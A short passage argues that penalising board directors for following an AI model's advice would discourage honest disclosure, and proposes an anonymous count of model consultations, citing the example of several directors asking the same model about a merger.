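Penalties would make the declarations less reliable. If directors lose their vote for following a model's advice, those who follow it will stop admitting it, and the board will hear only from those who consulted a model and ignored it. An anonymous count would probably get more honest answers. It could show, without naming anyone, that five of nine directors had asked the same model about a merger, which is reason enough to delay the vote and get a second opinion.
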